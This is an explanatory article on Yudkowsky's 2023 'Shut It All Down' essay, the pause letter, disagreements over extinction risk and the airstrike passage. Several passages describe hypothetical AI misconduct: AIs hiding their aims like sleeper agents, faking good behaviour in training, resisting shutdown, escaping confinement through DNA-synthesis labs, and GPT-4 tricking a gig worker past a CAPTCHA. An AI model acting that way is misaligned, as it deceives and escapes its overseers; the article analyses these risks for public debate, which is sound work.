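# Yudkowsky's 2023 "Shut It All Down" Essay and the 2025 Dispute over AI Extinction Warnings

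## March 2023: the pause letter and the author of the reply

"Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence. TIME published it on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky argued that the companies building ever more capable AI were on course to kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on the largest AI projects and said governments should be willing to enforce it with airstrikes. He was replying to an open letter published the same day, in which more than a thousand researchers, executives and public figures asked AI companies for a six-month pause. People who already worried about AI then disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had given the public a necessary warning or made their concern look absurd.

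### GPT-4 and the machines behind it

The letter and the essay were both reactions to GPT-4, a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) that the company OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. In an email quoted in the essay, Yudkowsky's partner described "seeing GPT4 blow away those standardized tests". Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, called GPT-4 the most powerful AI system ever released. He reported that researchers had sharply cut their estimates of the time left before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking.

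GPT-4's power was only part of what alarmed people. OpenAI's "system card", a document on the model's risks, recorded that testers could prompt GPT-4 to trick a gig worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Akhil (2023) pointed out in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that the company kept the details of the model itself secret. The firms were also plainly racing. After Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine in February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Yudkowsky quoted the line in TIME as a sign of how lightly the industry took the matter.

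Engineers build a model like GPT-4 by arranging billions of numbers, called weights, in repeating mathematical structures, rather than writing it line by line. A fairly simple optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights as it processes trillions of words. This computation, called a training run, can last months. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that an engineer can read ordinary software and see what it will do, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviour they will produce. The largest runs need thousands of specialised chips, known as GPUs, working together in one data center as a GPU cluster. Yudkowsky describes these clusters as "the large computer farms where the most powerful AIs are refined".

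People thought a government could stop a training run because training needs so much hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard reasons. A big cluster uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a state can keep them from buyers, which is much harder with data, algorithms or finished models. Officials can measure and verify amounts of computation. A few firms dominate several key steps in making the chips, including design, fabrication and printing circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light. A finished model has almost none of these properties, so training is about the last stage at which an inspector has something large and stationary to look for. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked over a file-sharing network within days of its release, and Akhil observed that anyone with the technical skill could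 then run it on a home computer.

Regulators care about what a model can do, and the computation used to train it is a proxy for that. Most researchers in 2023 thought it was a good proxy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). But better training algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation, so a fixed limit becomes less strict every year. Yudkowsky recognized this and wanted to lower the limit over time.

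### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, a week before it was made public. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several other nonprofits. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Some people suspected Elon Musk of trying to slow a competitor, but Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

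The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and if the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute also wanted lawmakers to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. It conceded that all this would take longer than six months. It cited as a precedent the biologists who halted experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975.

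The letter was urgent but cautious. Its drafters asked whether society should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, and whether it should automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilization. The letter does not contain the word "extinction", and it ends by hoping for a long "AI summer".

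The signatories included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. At least four Google employees were on the list, three of them from its AI lab DeepMind. No one from OpenAI was on the list, although the name of its chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared there briefly.

Sources disagree on how many people signed the letter in the first days. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in Fortune on 29 March, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 by Friday 31 March. The institute's newsletter, also dated 31 March, reported over 30,000. Pranksters had added false names when the letter leaked ahead of its embargo, and the institute had to tighten its checks, so the lower figures may count only the names it had verified and posted, and the higher one everybody who had filled in the form. The institute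 may also have revised the newsletter later. The safest reading is that the public list had between one and two thousand names in the first three days. By 2026 the counter on the institute's site stood at 31,810.

The letter drew criticism from two researchers whose work it cited. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that focusing on speculative dangers meant ignoring people AI was already harming. Shiri Dori-Hacohen said AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

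Yudkowsky had the opposite complaint. He wrote in TIME that the pause would be "better than no moratorium" and that he respected everyone who had signed, but he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". The letter focused on AI that could compete with humans, while he worried about what would happen after AI surpassed them, a line he thought a lab might cross without noticing. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to bring AI to its abilities at the time, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, or thirty years rather than six months. He would have backed the six-month pause if a plan for survival had depended on it, but he knew of none.

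### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky was 43 and had worked on AI for more than two decades. In 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and that around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, now called alignment.

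Training rewards behaviour, but a system can behave well for reasons its makers never wanted. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, yet led to humans who crave ice cream. A weak system with a slightly wrong aim is a nuisance. The fear is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, because people might be unable to switch off or correct such a system once it was pursuing other goals.

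From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities of people who might work on the problem, including the "rationality community", a loose network devoted to clearer reasoning. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical theory, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that that programme had "largely failed". The institute spent the next two years looking for other plans.

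On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Kraus describes the post as only ostensibly an April Fool's joke. MIRI did not adopt a policy of giving up, but the pessimism was Yudkowsky's real view.

He defined "dignity" as a measure on the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity. A project that lifts the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 therefore scores about as well as one that lifts it from a half to two thirds, although in the first case humanity would still almost certainly die out. He wanted to give people a reason to do useful work without having to believe it would probably succeed. Yudkowsky also gave two pieces of advice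 in the post that bear on what came a year later. He told readers not to run through the streets wailing, because the public would come to associate the belief that extinction was likely with people who had lost control of themselves, and he told them not to pretend that things were fine.

Later in 2022 he set out his reasons at length in *AGI Ruin*. He thought ordinary science could solve alignment given a century and unlimited attempts, but he expected the need to succeed early, and on the first serious attempt, to be fatal. He gave an example from the history of neural networks. For decades researchers used a complicated formula, the sigmoid, at each artificial neuron, until someone noticed that a trivial one (keep the number if it is positive, otherwise put zero) worked much better. He argued that nobody will have decades to find similarly simple tricks for aligning a superintelligence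 if the first failure kills the experimenters.

Yudkowsky was sure of defeat, and his essay partly explains why he wrote for a news magazine anyway. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the risk, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI, then. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and it gave him "a tiny flash of hope". Even so, in a 2023 talk preserved in *A Transcription of the TED Talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he remarked that he had more or less founded the field, then said, "I consider myself to have failed." Altman had meanwhile credited him with having "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", which Bhaimiya suggests, in *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, was a jab.

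### How far the estimates diverged

Most people who shared Yudkowsky's worry were less certain than he was. They usually describe the disagreement in terms of p(doom), a person's estimated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Two weeks before the essay, the blogger Scott Alexander collected some estimates in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023).

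| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 10–20% |
| Average person working on alignment | about 30% |
| Scott Alexander himself | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, philanthropic funder (on a related question) | 50% |
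| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90% |

Alexander warned that the list made Yudkowsky's view look more unusual than it was, because other pessimists had rarely published a number. Yudkowsky has sometimes given a more exact figure. According to Kraus, he told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

The figures are less precise than they look, partly because "doom" can mean several things. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly ruined its future in that time. He advised readers to treat such numbers as having half a significant figure.

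Still, the gap between 3 percent and over 90 remains under any definition, and Alexander's explanation of it is useful. He reasoned that before any AI can kill everyone, there will be weaker ones, perhaps as clever as the greatest human scientists, that mostly do what people ask. Millions of them could work on alignment or on defences, and he expected this help to arrive in time. The pessimists answer that some or all of these AIs may be like sleeper agents, with good reason to hide their own aims, and that their solutions will be convincing but wrong. In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI intended to have a future AI do "our AI alignment homework" and that just hearing of this plan should make a sensible person panic. Someone with Alexander's view can see a pause as time to study each generation of models before building the next, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the later generations must not be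 built.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the essay's warning in a book for the general public. Many of the people who had argued over the essay argued again about how plainly to speak of extinction, and this time they could draw on the essay itself.

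## What the essay argued and what it asked governments to do

Yudkowsky did not number his premises in TIME, but his case for a ban comes down to six claims:

1. A superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would not care about people, or about any other sentient life.
2. Humans would lose a conflict with it.
3. The first failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it and try again.
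4. Research on safety is far behind research on capability and could reasonably need another thirty years.
5. AI companies cannot stop on their own, because each expects the others to carry on.
6. Governments therefore have to stop all of them.

Yudkowsky thought people could in principle survive a superhuman AI, but that doing so would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a kind of AI whose inner workings people could read. Many of his serious critics accept much of the list. Nine months before the essay came out, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but disputed most of Yudkowsky's reasons for being sure of it.

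### Why an AI would not care

Yudkowsky wrote that engineers might be able to make an AI care about sentient life, but that nobody yet knows how. He argued that an AI without that care would neither love nor hate people, and could use their atoms for something else. The essay offers little other argument for its most important claim.

Readers on AI risk forums noticed that two standard arguments were missing from the essay. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on its goals, so a brilliant AI could pursue something people find pointless. The other is instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so AIs with very different goals would tend to gather resources and try to avoid being switched off. A reader needs arguments like these to see why an AI that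 is indifferent to people would kill them.

Outsiders noticed the gap too. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good), one participant said they had shown the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend found it hard to understand why an AI would want to kill everyone. Another thought the essay was overwrought, especially given the missing links in its argument. Both still wanted more safeguards, the first because experts seemed worried and the second because powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving technology sounded dangerous.

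Yudkowsky and Soares supplied the missing step in their 2025 book. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, one of the book's explicit premises is that a superintelligence "almost surely will want something that, as a side effect, destroys us", and the two men defend this premise at length.

Their defence relies on a comparison with natural selection, which critics have attacked. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer match, because engineers can deliberately shape what they train. If someone bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he would expect friendly, correctable people across the whole present range of human ability. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, look at the results and devise new tests. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares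 confuse incomplete understanding with lack of control, since people grew crops for millennia without knowing any biochemistry. This argument is less persuasive, because crops cannot make plans as a superintelligent AI could.

The breeding comparison also has a weakness, which Christiano concedes elsewhere in the same post. Above some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all behave well in training, because that is how they keep their influence. A breeder who sees only behaviour could then no longer tell a friendly animal from one that was pretending. This evidence makes the first premise plausible, but nobody has shown it to be nearly certain.

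### Losing, and losing only once

Yudkowsky compared humanity in a conflict with AI to a ten-year-old playing the chess program Stockfish, and to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He told readers to picture an alien civilization that thinks at millions of times human speed and starts out confined to computers, rather than a bookish mind sending malicious emails. He argued that it would not stay confined, because some laboratories will make proteins from emailed DNA sequences, and an AI could use those laboratories to build artificial life or machines that assemble things molecule by molecule.

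Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if an incredibly powerful AI with the wrong goals were running on a server farm. But he argues that such an AI would not appear in a world like today's. Training favours systems that do impressive things, so before any AI could build molecular machines, others would have done something slightly less impressive. Those earlier systems would already have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. Kraus makes the related point that cheap, fast models could read a stronger model's memory and messages for signs of scheming. There might also be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, many with reason to oppose it.

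Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agents might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the first, because the weaker systems are a defence only if people can align them. Otherwise, having billions of them makes things worse.

Christiano also accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first *critical* try and that they can learn nothing useful from experiments before it. He accepts the first but rejects the second, because researchers can build toy models of alignment failure, set standards for understanding a model's internals, and check whether they meet them. Yudkowsky and Soares think such practice has limited value, because an AI that people can safely test is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on it to expecting a spacecraft to survive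 near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

Kraus replies that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp break. If capability rises smoothly, researchers get many warnings because each generation is a slightly harder test of the same methods, but if it jumps, they may learn very little from the last safe test. Yudkowsky's TIME essay gave no argument for a jump. Christiano does concede to him that companies can sell valuable AI without having solved alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time.

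### Where the thirty years came from

Yudkowsky gave no reason why making AI safe should take half the time already spent on making it capable, so his estimate of thirty years is best read as meaning "far longer than six months". More informatively, he wrote that if anyone held AGI research to the engineering standards of a bridge meant to carry a couple of thousand cars, the whole field would close the next day. Bridge engineers know how much load their concrete will bear, but nobody has equivalent figures for a neural network.

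Christiano replies that people mostly do not know how hard alignment is. He thinks Yudkowsky's confidence comes largely from Yudkowsky's own experience of working on it, but that society as a whole had put in very little effort, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky likewise rejects the inference from "we haven't figured out how to align an AI" to "if transformative AI comes soon, we're doomed". These are good objections to certainty, but they give little comfort, because Christiano himself says that the problem may well be very hard and that people may well fail even if it is easy.

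### From the danger to a ban

Yudkowsky reported that many researchers building these systems expected a catastrophe, and that more of them said so in private than in public. They kept working because they expected others to continue if they quit. A lab that stopped alone would lose its income and barely change the risk of catastrophe. He wanted the rest of humanity to solve this problem for the industry.

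Some forum readers disagreed that the race was a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, whoever breaks the agreement comes out ahead, but a company that wins the race to an AI that kills everyone dies with its competitors. Anyone who fully believed Yudkowsky would have no reason to race. Companies race because they think the risk is lower than he does, which suggests that they need evidence more than a treaty. This objection is correct but incomplete, because evidence rarely persuades everyone, and if his first three premises are true, one unconvinced company is enough to kill everyone.

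Christiano had called "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous. He was still more hopeful about it than Yudkowsky, who in 2022 seemed to put more faith in a "pivotal act", in which a lab that had aligned a powerful AI would use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano replied that success through ordinary political influence would be historically unusual, but that its chances were much better than those Yudkowsky gave to human survival. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay moved toward the approach Christiano had recommended.

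Many readers balked at the harm a ban might cause. Judged only by survival, a ban is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance of some comparable disaster, such as a war over enforcing it. Someone who thinks a ban would cut the risk of extinction from 95 percent to 50 should accept it even if it adds a 40 percent risk of its own, while someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 3 percent to 1 should refuse unless the added risk is below 2 percent. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread wrote that the plan made sense for a person who put the chance of extinction above 99 percent but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like himself and most experts, put it below 20. Milder controls pass the test at much lower estimates, and Kraus, who thinks Yudkowsky's certainty is premature, still considers even a "small" chance of extinction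 arguably too high.

The case for the ban depends on how likely extinction is, but the essay gave TIME's readers no figure for that probability. Yudkowsky began by calling everyone's death "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI under current conditions, but within a few paragraphs he wrote simply that "we are all going to die". A forum reader who worked full time on AI risk objected that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support such a claim without any stated uncertainty. Another asked whether anyone demanded the same caution from companies that talk as if everybody will still be alive after AGI. The first reader said yes, and it is better to hold both sides to that standard.

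### The terms

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large training runs and large GPU clusters, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would track every GPU sold, cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. They would immediately sign agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

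The difference from the Future of Life Institute's letter is one of kind as well as length.

| | Pause letter | Yudkowsky's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | At least six months | Indefinite |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs and large GPU clusters |
| What may continue | Other AI research and development | Anything under a falling cap on training compute; perhaps some biology systems |
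| Who must comply | All AI labs | Every country, including its government and military |
| Tracking of hardware | Large pools of computing power | Every GPU sold |
| If someone refuses | Governments impose a moratorium | Allied states use force, including airstrikes |

Yudkowsky would have considered one exception, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, provided they were not trained on internet text and did not begin to talk or plan. He would drop the exception if it complicated matters even slightly. It probably would, because an inspector who finds a building full of GPUs cannot easily tell from outside what the owners are training.

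Yudkowsky also gave no number for the cap and named no body to run the inspections. He set no condition for lifting the ban, although his argument implies that it should last until somebody knows how to make superhuman AI safe. Closing every large cluster would go further than a ban on training, since companies use the same chips to run finished models for their customers.

Yudkowsky had in mind a worldwide ban enforced by a coalition of nuclear powers, even on a country such as Russia that stayed out. In a clarification two days after publication, he wrote that a plan requiring every state to join voluntarily would be impossible.

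### The lost tooth and the hopeless request

Just before its list of demands, the essay quotes an email about GPT-4's test scores that Yudkowsky's partner sent him on 16 March, printed with her permission. A child named Nina had lost a tooth that same day, "in the usual way that children do". His partner worried that telling him would heighten his grief, but she preferred that to each of them suffering alone.

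He used the email to show that people close to the subject meant what they said. He wrote that when insiders were grieving over a daughter's first lost tooth because they did not expect her to grow up, the time for "playing political chess about a six-month moratorium" was over. After listing his demands, he wrote that if governments adopted them, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened and that Nina might live. He thought policymakers would agree to something so large only once they realised that their own children would die too.

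The passage explains why he asked for so much, but it isn't evidence for any of the six premises. One forum critic objected to his calling it "the insider conversation", since it came from the partner of a man whose views were at the far end of expert opinion. Scott Alexander's list of estimates supports the critic's point. But another reader, who also had a daughter, wrote of having felt exactly the same for two years.

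"I do not expect that policy proposal to be adopted, in real life," Yudkowsky wrote in the clarification of 31 March. He expected everyone to die. He had spent twenty years trying to create better options, and he was now describing what would be enough to save people if a great many of them one day decided that they wanted to live. Saying that no government would agree is therefore not an objection to his argument. A fairer criticism is that he gave a half-convinced official little idea of where to begin, beyond remarking that a six-month pause was better than nothing.

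### What he predicted and what readers heard

Yudkowsky's main prediction was that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under conditions like those of 2023, every human and all other biological life would die shortly afterwards. He did not predict when superintelligence would arrive, or that GPT-4 or its successor would kill anyone. His figure of thirty years was a guess about how long safety research would take.

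Some readers took the essay as a warning about chatbots and replied that ChatGPT has no will or consciousness, although Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on consciousness. Others thought he had called for nuclear strikes, which he denied. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread predicted a more lasting misreading, that people would assume the doomsayers had overreacted if AI kept improving for a few years and nothing very bad happened.

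Yudkowsky's prediction of human extinction remains untested in late 2026, because no one has yet built the kind of AI he described. It would also be hard to disprove, because he limited it to "anything remotely like the current circumstances", and almost any good outcome could be attributed to a change in circumstances. Christiano had already complained that Yudkowsky made too few concrete predictions to be judged by. One that Christiano did find was that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. AI development became a large industry instead, and the essay's proposal depends on this, because inspectors can find a large industry's data centers much more easily than a small group's computers.

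### How the factual claims have aged

The only future model Yudkowsky named was GPT-5. He wrote that if it was as big a step beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been beyond GPT-3, people could no longer justifiably call such systems "probably not self-aware". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The research group Epoch AI compared the two steps on the tests that mattered most in each period and found dramatic improvements both times, though it described its method as naive. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, was less impressed. He found the model about level with rivals on PhD-level science questions and no better than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on a test of abstract reasoning.

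These findings are compatible because Wildeford compared GPT-5 with that summer's competing models, while Epoch AI compared it with a model more than two years older. Yudkowsky's condition was also based on a comparison with the older model, and it was roughly met. It is unclear whether his conclusion follows, because there is still no accepted test for awareness in a machine.

He also wrote that capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment. The trend in capabilities since then supports him. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index of tests rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. No comparable index exists for alignment, so nobody can say how large the gap is. His claim that "we have no idea how to decode anything" inside these networks was too strong even in 2023, because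 researchers had already published partial analyses. Christiano thought him unreasonably pessimistic about such work and mostly ignorant of its current state. But Kraus still described chatbots as "fundamentally opaque" at the end of 2025.

The plan that he said should make any sensible person panic, having AI do the alignment homework, is now a working research method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI cleverer than they are. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

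(student's score after training − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

A result of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, each with its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, then reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000. The copies shared their findings on a forum and could submit their attempts to a server for scoring.

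The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the gain disappeared in production. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, describes a broader attempt in which Claude, working by itself, trained models to do better on public tests for common failures.

Yudkowsky was worried about work that nobody can score. He and Soares argue that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right, while Christiano thinks that checking an idea is much easier than producing one in virtually every field. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it used a server to score the work. Anthropic wants to hand over well-specified problems so that its staff have more time for vaguer ones that need human judgment. Yudkowsky's call to panic looks excessive now for the well-specified problems, but no experiment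 has yet answered his objection for the vaguer ones.

His remark that DeepMind had "no plan at all" was unfair when he made it. The lab had an alignment team, and *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* had presented eight members' views on his arguments. Three weeks before the essay, members of the team had posted slides outlining their strategy. However, the slides carried a notice that DeepMind had not officially endorsed them, and the team hoped its methods would work early enough in training that they would never have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence.

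The remark is now out of date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets out two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that has the right aims, using methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. They then add monitoring and access controls, meant to limit the harm if the training fails. Yudkowsky had asked for a plan that would let people build superhuman AI and survive, but the paper only briefly outlines how its methods might combine into a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe.

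## The airstrike passage: treaty enforcement, violence and nuclear risk

Much of the anger at Yudkowsky's TIME essay was about two sentences in his list of demands. In the first, he wrote that if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should be less afraid of a shooting war between nations than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he asked governments to state explicitly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear countries were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

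Yudkowsky defended the passage on Twitter over the next two days, in posts that explain the proposal and in places change it. Copies of the essay on AI forums include these posts as addenda dated 30 and 31 March.

### What he proposed

The essay proposes a strike only if a country has refused to join a worldwide agreement, which nobody had negotiated. Some people misread the passage as a demand to bomb data centers at once.

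The airstrike sentence is about a country outside the agreement, though it is easy to read as a threat against countries that sign the treaty and then cheat. Yudkowsky would presumably have supported force against them too, since he allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries.

Yudkowsky proposed a conventional strike on a country that had stayed out of the treaty. The essay includes no ultimatum, sanctions or inspection before the strike. Its trigger is also very broad, since many universities own something that one could call a GPU cluster. The addendum of 31 March narrows the target to a data center "that might kill everyone on Earth" and has the allies announce well in advance what would make them attack. Yudkowsky thought both world wars had started because countries were unclear about what they would fight over, and he did not want Russia to build a cluster in the belief that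 the allies would back down. Sanctions come up only in the addendum of 30 March, as one of the burdens an effective treaty may bring, and he never made them a condition for using force.

The word "rogue" also caused some confusion. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread that jacquesthibs (2023) started about the essay, Greg Colbourn took it to mean a reckless private group or even a terrorist cell. Another commenter, Jason, replied that unless such a group worked from a ship in international waters, its data center would be on some country's territory, and bombing it would seriously violate that country's sovereignty. He also doubted that anyone could build AGI without the acquiescence of the state they were in.

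The most damaging reading was that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons first. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology", but he had written no such thing. In the second addendum, he supported the taboo on first use and explained that the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by a country whose data center the allies had bombed with conventional weapons.

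The addendum is more extreme than the essay in one respect, though. In TIME, Yudkowsky accepted "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. Two days later he wrote that if Britain, the United States and China believed large training runs might annihilate humanity, it would not be in their interest to let Russia build a large GPU farm, even if Russia were certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vice's headline was therefore roughly right about his priorities, although its claim about nuclear threats was false.

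Yudkowsky blamed the misreading on people who had primed others to see something that was not there, but that does not explain all of it. On LessWrong, the main forum of the rationality community, where readers tend to know his views well, one commenter accused him of calling for nuclear strikes on AI facilities. After rereading the essay, the commenter withdrew the charge and admitted misremembering it, but still thought Yudkowsky came dangerously close to hoping for war. Someone else thought the correction was beside the point, because provoking a country into a nuclear second strike by attacking it over a treaty it had never signed would be bad whoever launched first. The same number of people might die either way, though the correction matters for judging what Yudkowsky advocated.

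### Whether it was a call for violence

When people accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, he replied that all law rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, he argued, and the police will shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war that kills people outright. He said he had learned to admit this from George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. Orwell thought totalitarians won support for brutal policies by describing mass graves in vague euphemisms. Heinlein thought it beneath a citizen's dignity to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who carried guns on that citizen's behalf. Yudkowsky complained that his critics were punishing him for following these principles. He had been frank about the force a treaty might require so that anyone who thought it too much could honestly argue the point.

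Yudkowsky granted that he saw little moral difference between using force and threatening it without ever having to use it. This rules out the easiest defence of the airstrike passage, that allies who made a credible threat would never have to carry it out.

He then distinguished lawful from unlawful force. When people say they oppose violence, he argued, they do not mean that nobody may punch a mugger or that the state may not collect taxes. He gave the example of a city councillor who enforces rules that block new housing. Yudkowsky thinks such rules are wrong and admits that they are backed by force. But he argued that anyone who shot the councillor would harm society, and would misuse language by calling the councillor violent. He added that lawful force is not always good and unlawful force is not always bad, and mentioned John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

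Yudkowsky's essay called for violence in the sense that it asked governments to be ready to kill, as does everybody who wants their country to have an army. An airstrike on a data center would probably kill the people working there. Having appealed to Orwell, he is badly placed to object to the word "violence" in this sense, because Orwell distrusted phrases like "treaty enforcement". But he did not urge people to commit unlawful attacks, since he was asking governments to act under a treaty. Whether talk of extinction might still move private individuals to violence is a separate question. His critics should have mentioned the conditions he attached.

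### Enforcing a treaty on a country that never signed it

The distinction between lawful and unlawful force helps Yudkowsky only if the strike would be lawful. David Mathers raised this problem in jacquesthibs's thread the day after the essay appeared. He first complained that a very prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even on nuclear powers. He took this as a reason to reject naive utilitarianism, in which a quick calculation of expected value justifies crazy-sounding acts. Daniel Eth pointed out that Yudkowsky was not calling for any specific strike now, and Mathers edited his comment. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed with Mathers about crazy-sounding acts but defended the policy, saying that "international treaties with teeth" were plausibly necessary.

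Mathers wrote that Yudkowsky's proposal "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism", because it meant attacking any country that built AI above a certain level, whether or not that country had signed the treaty. He also thought the words "with teeth" obscured the fact that they were discussing war.

Eth answered by citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. If a country stayed out of the treaty and flagrantly built such weapons, he would expect the treaty's members to retaliate, possibly with military force, and he believed that the people who pushed for the convention would have considered this acceptable. He added that force might never be necessary. If the major powers had agreed on a ban, smaller countries might shut down a rogue data center when asked, and diplomacy and sanctions would come before any bombing. Bensinger agreed, and thought Yudkowsky was unusual mainly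 in being frank about what it would mean to treat AGI like nuclear proliferation.

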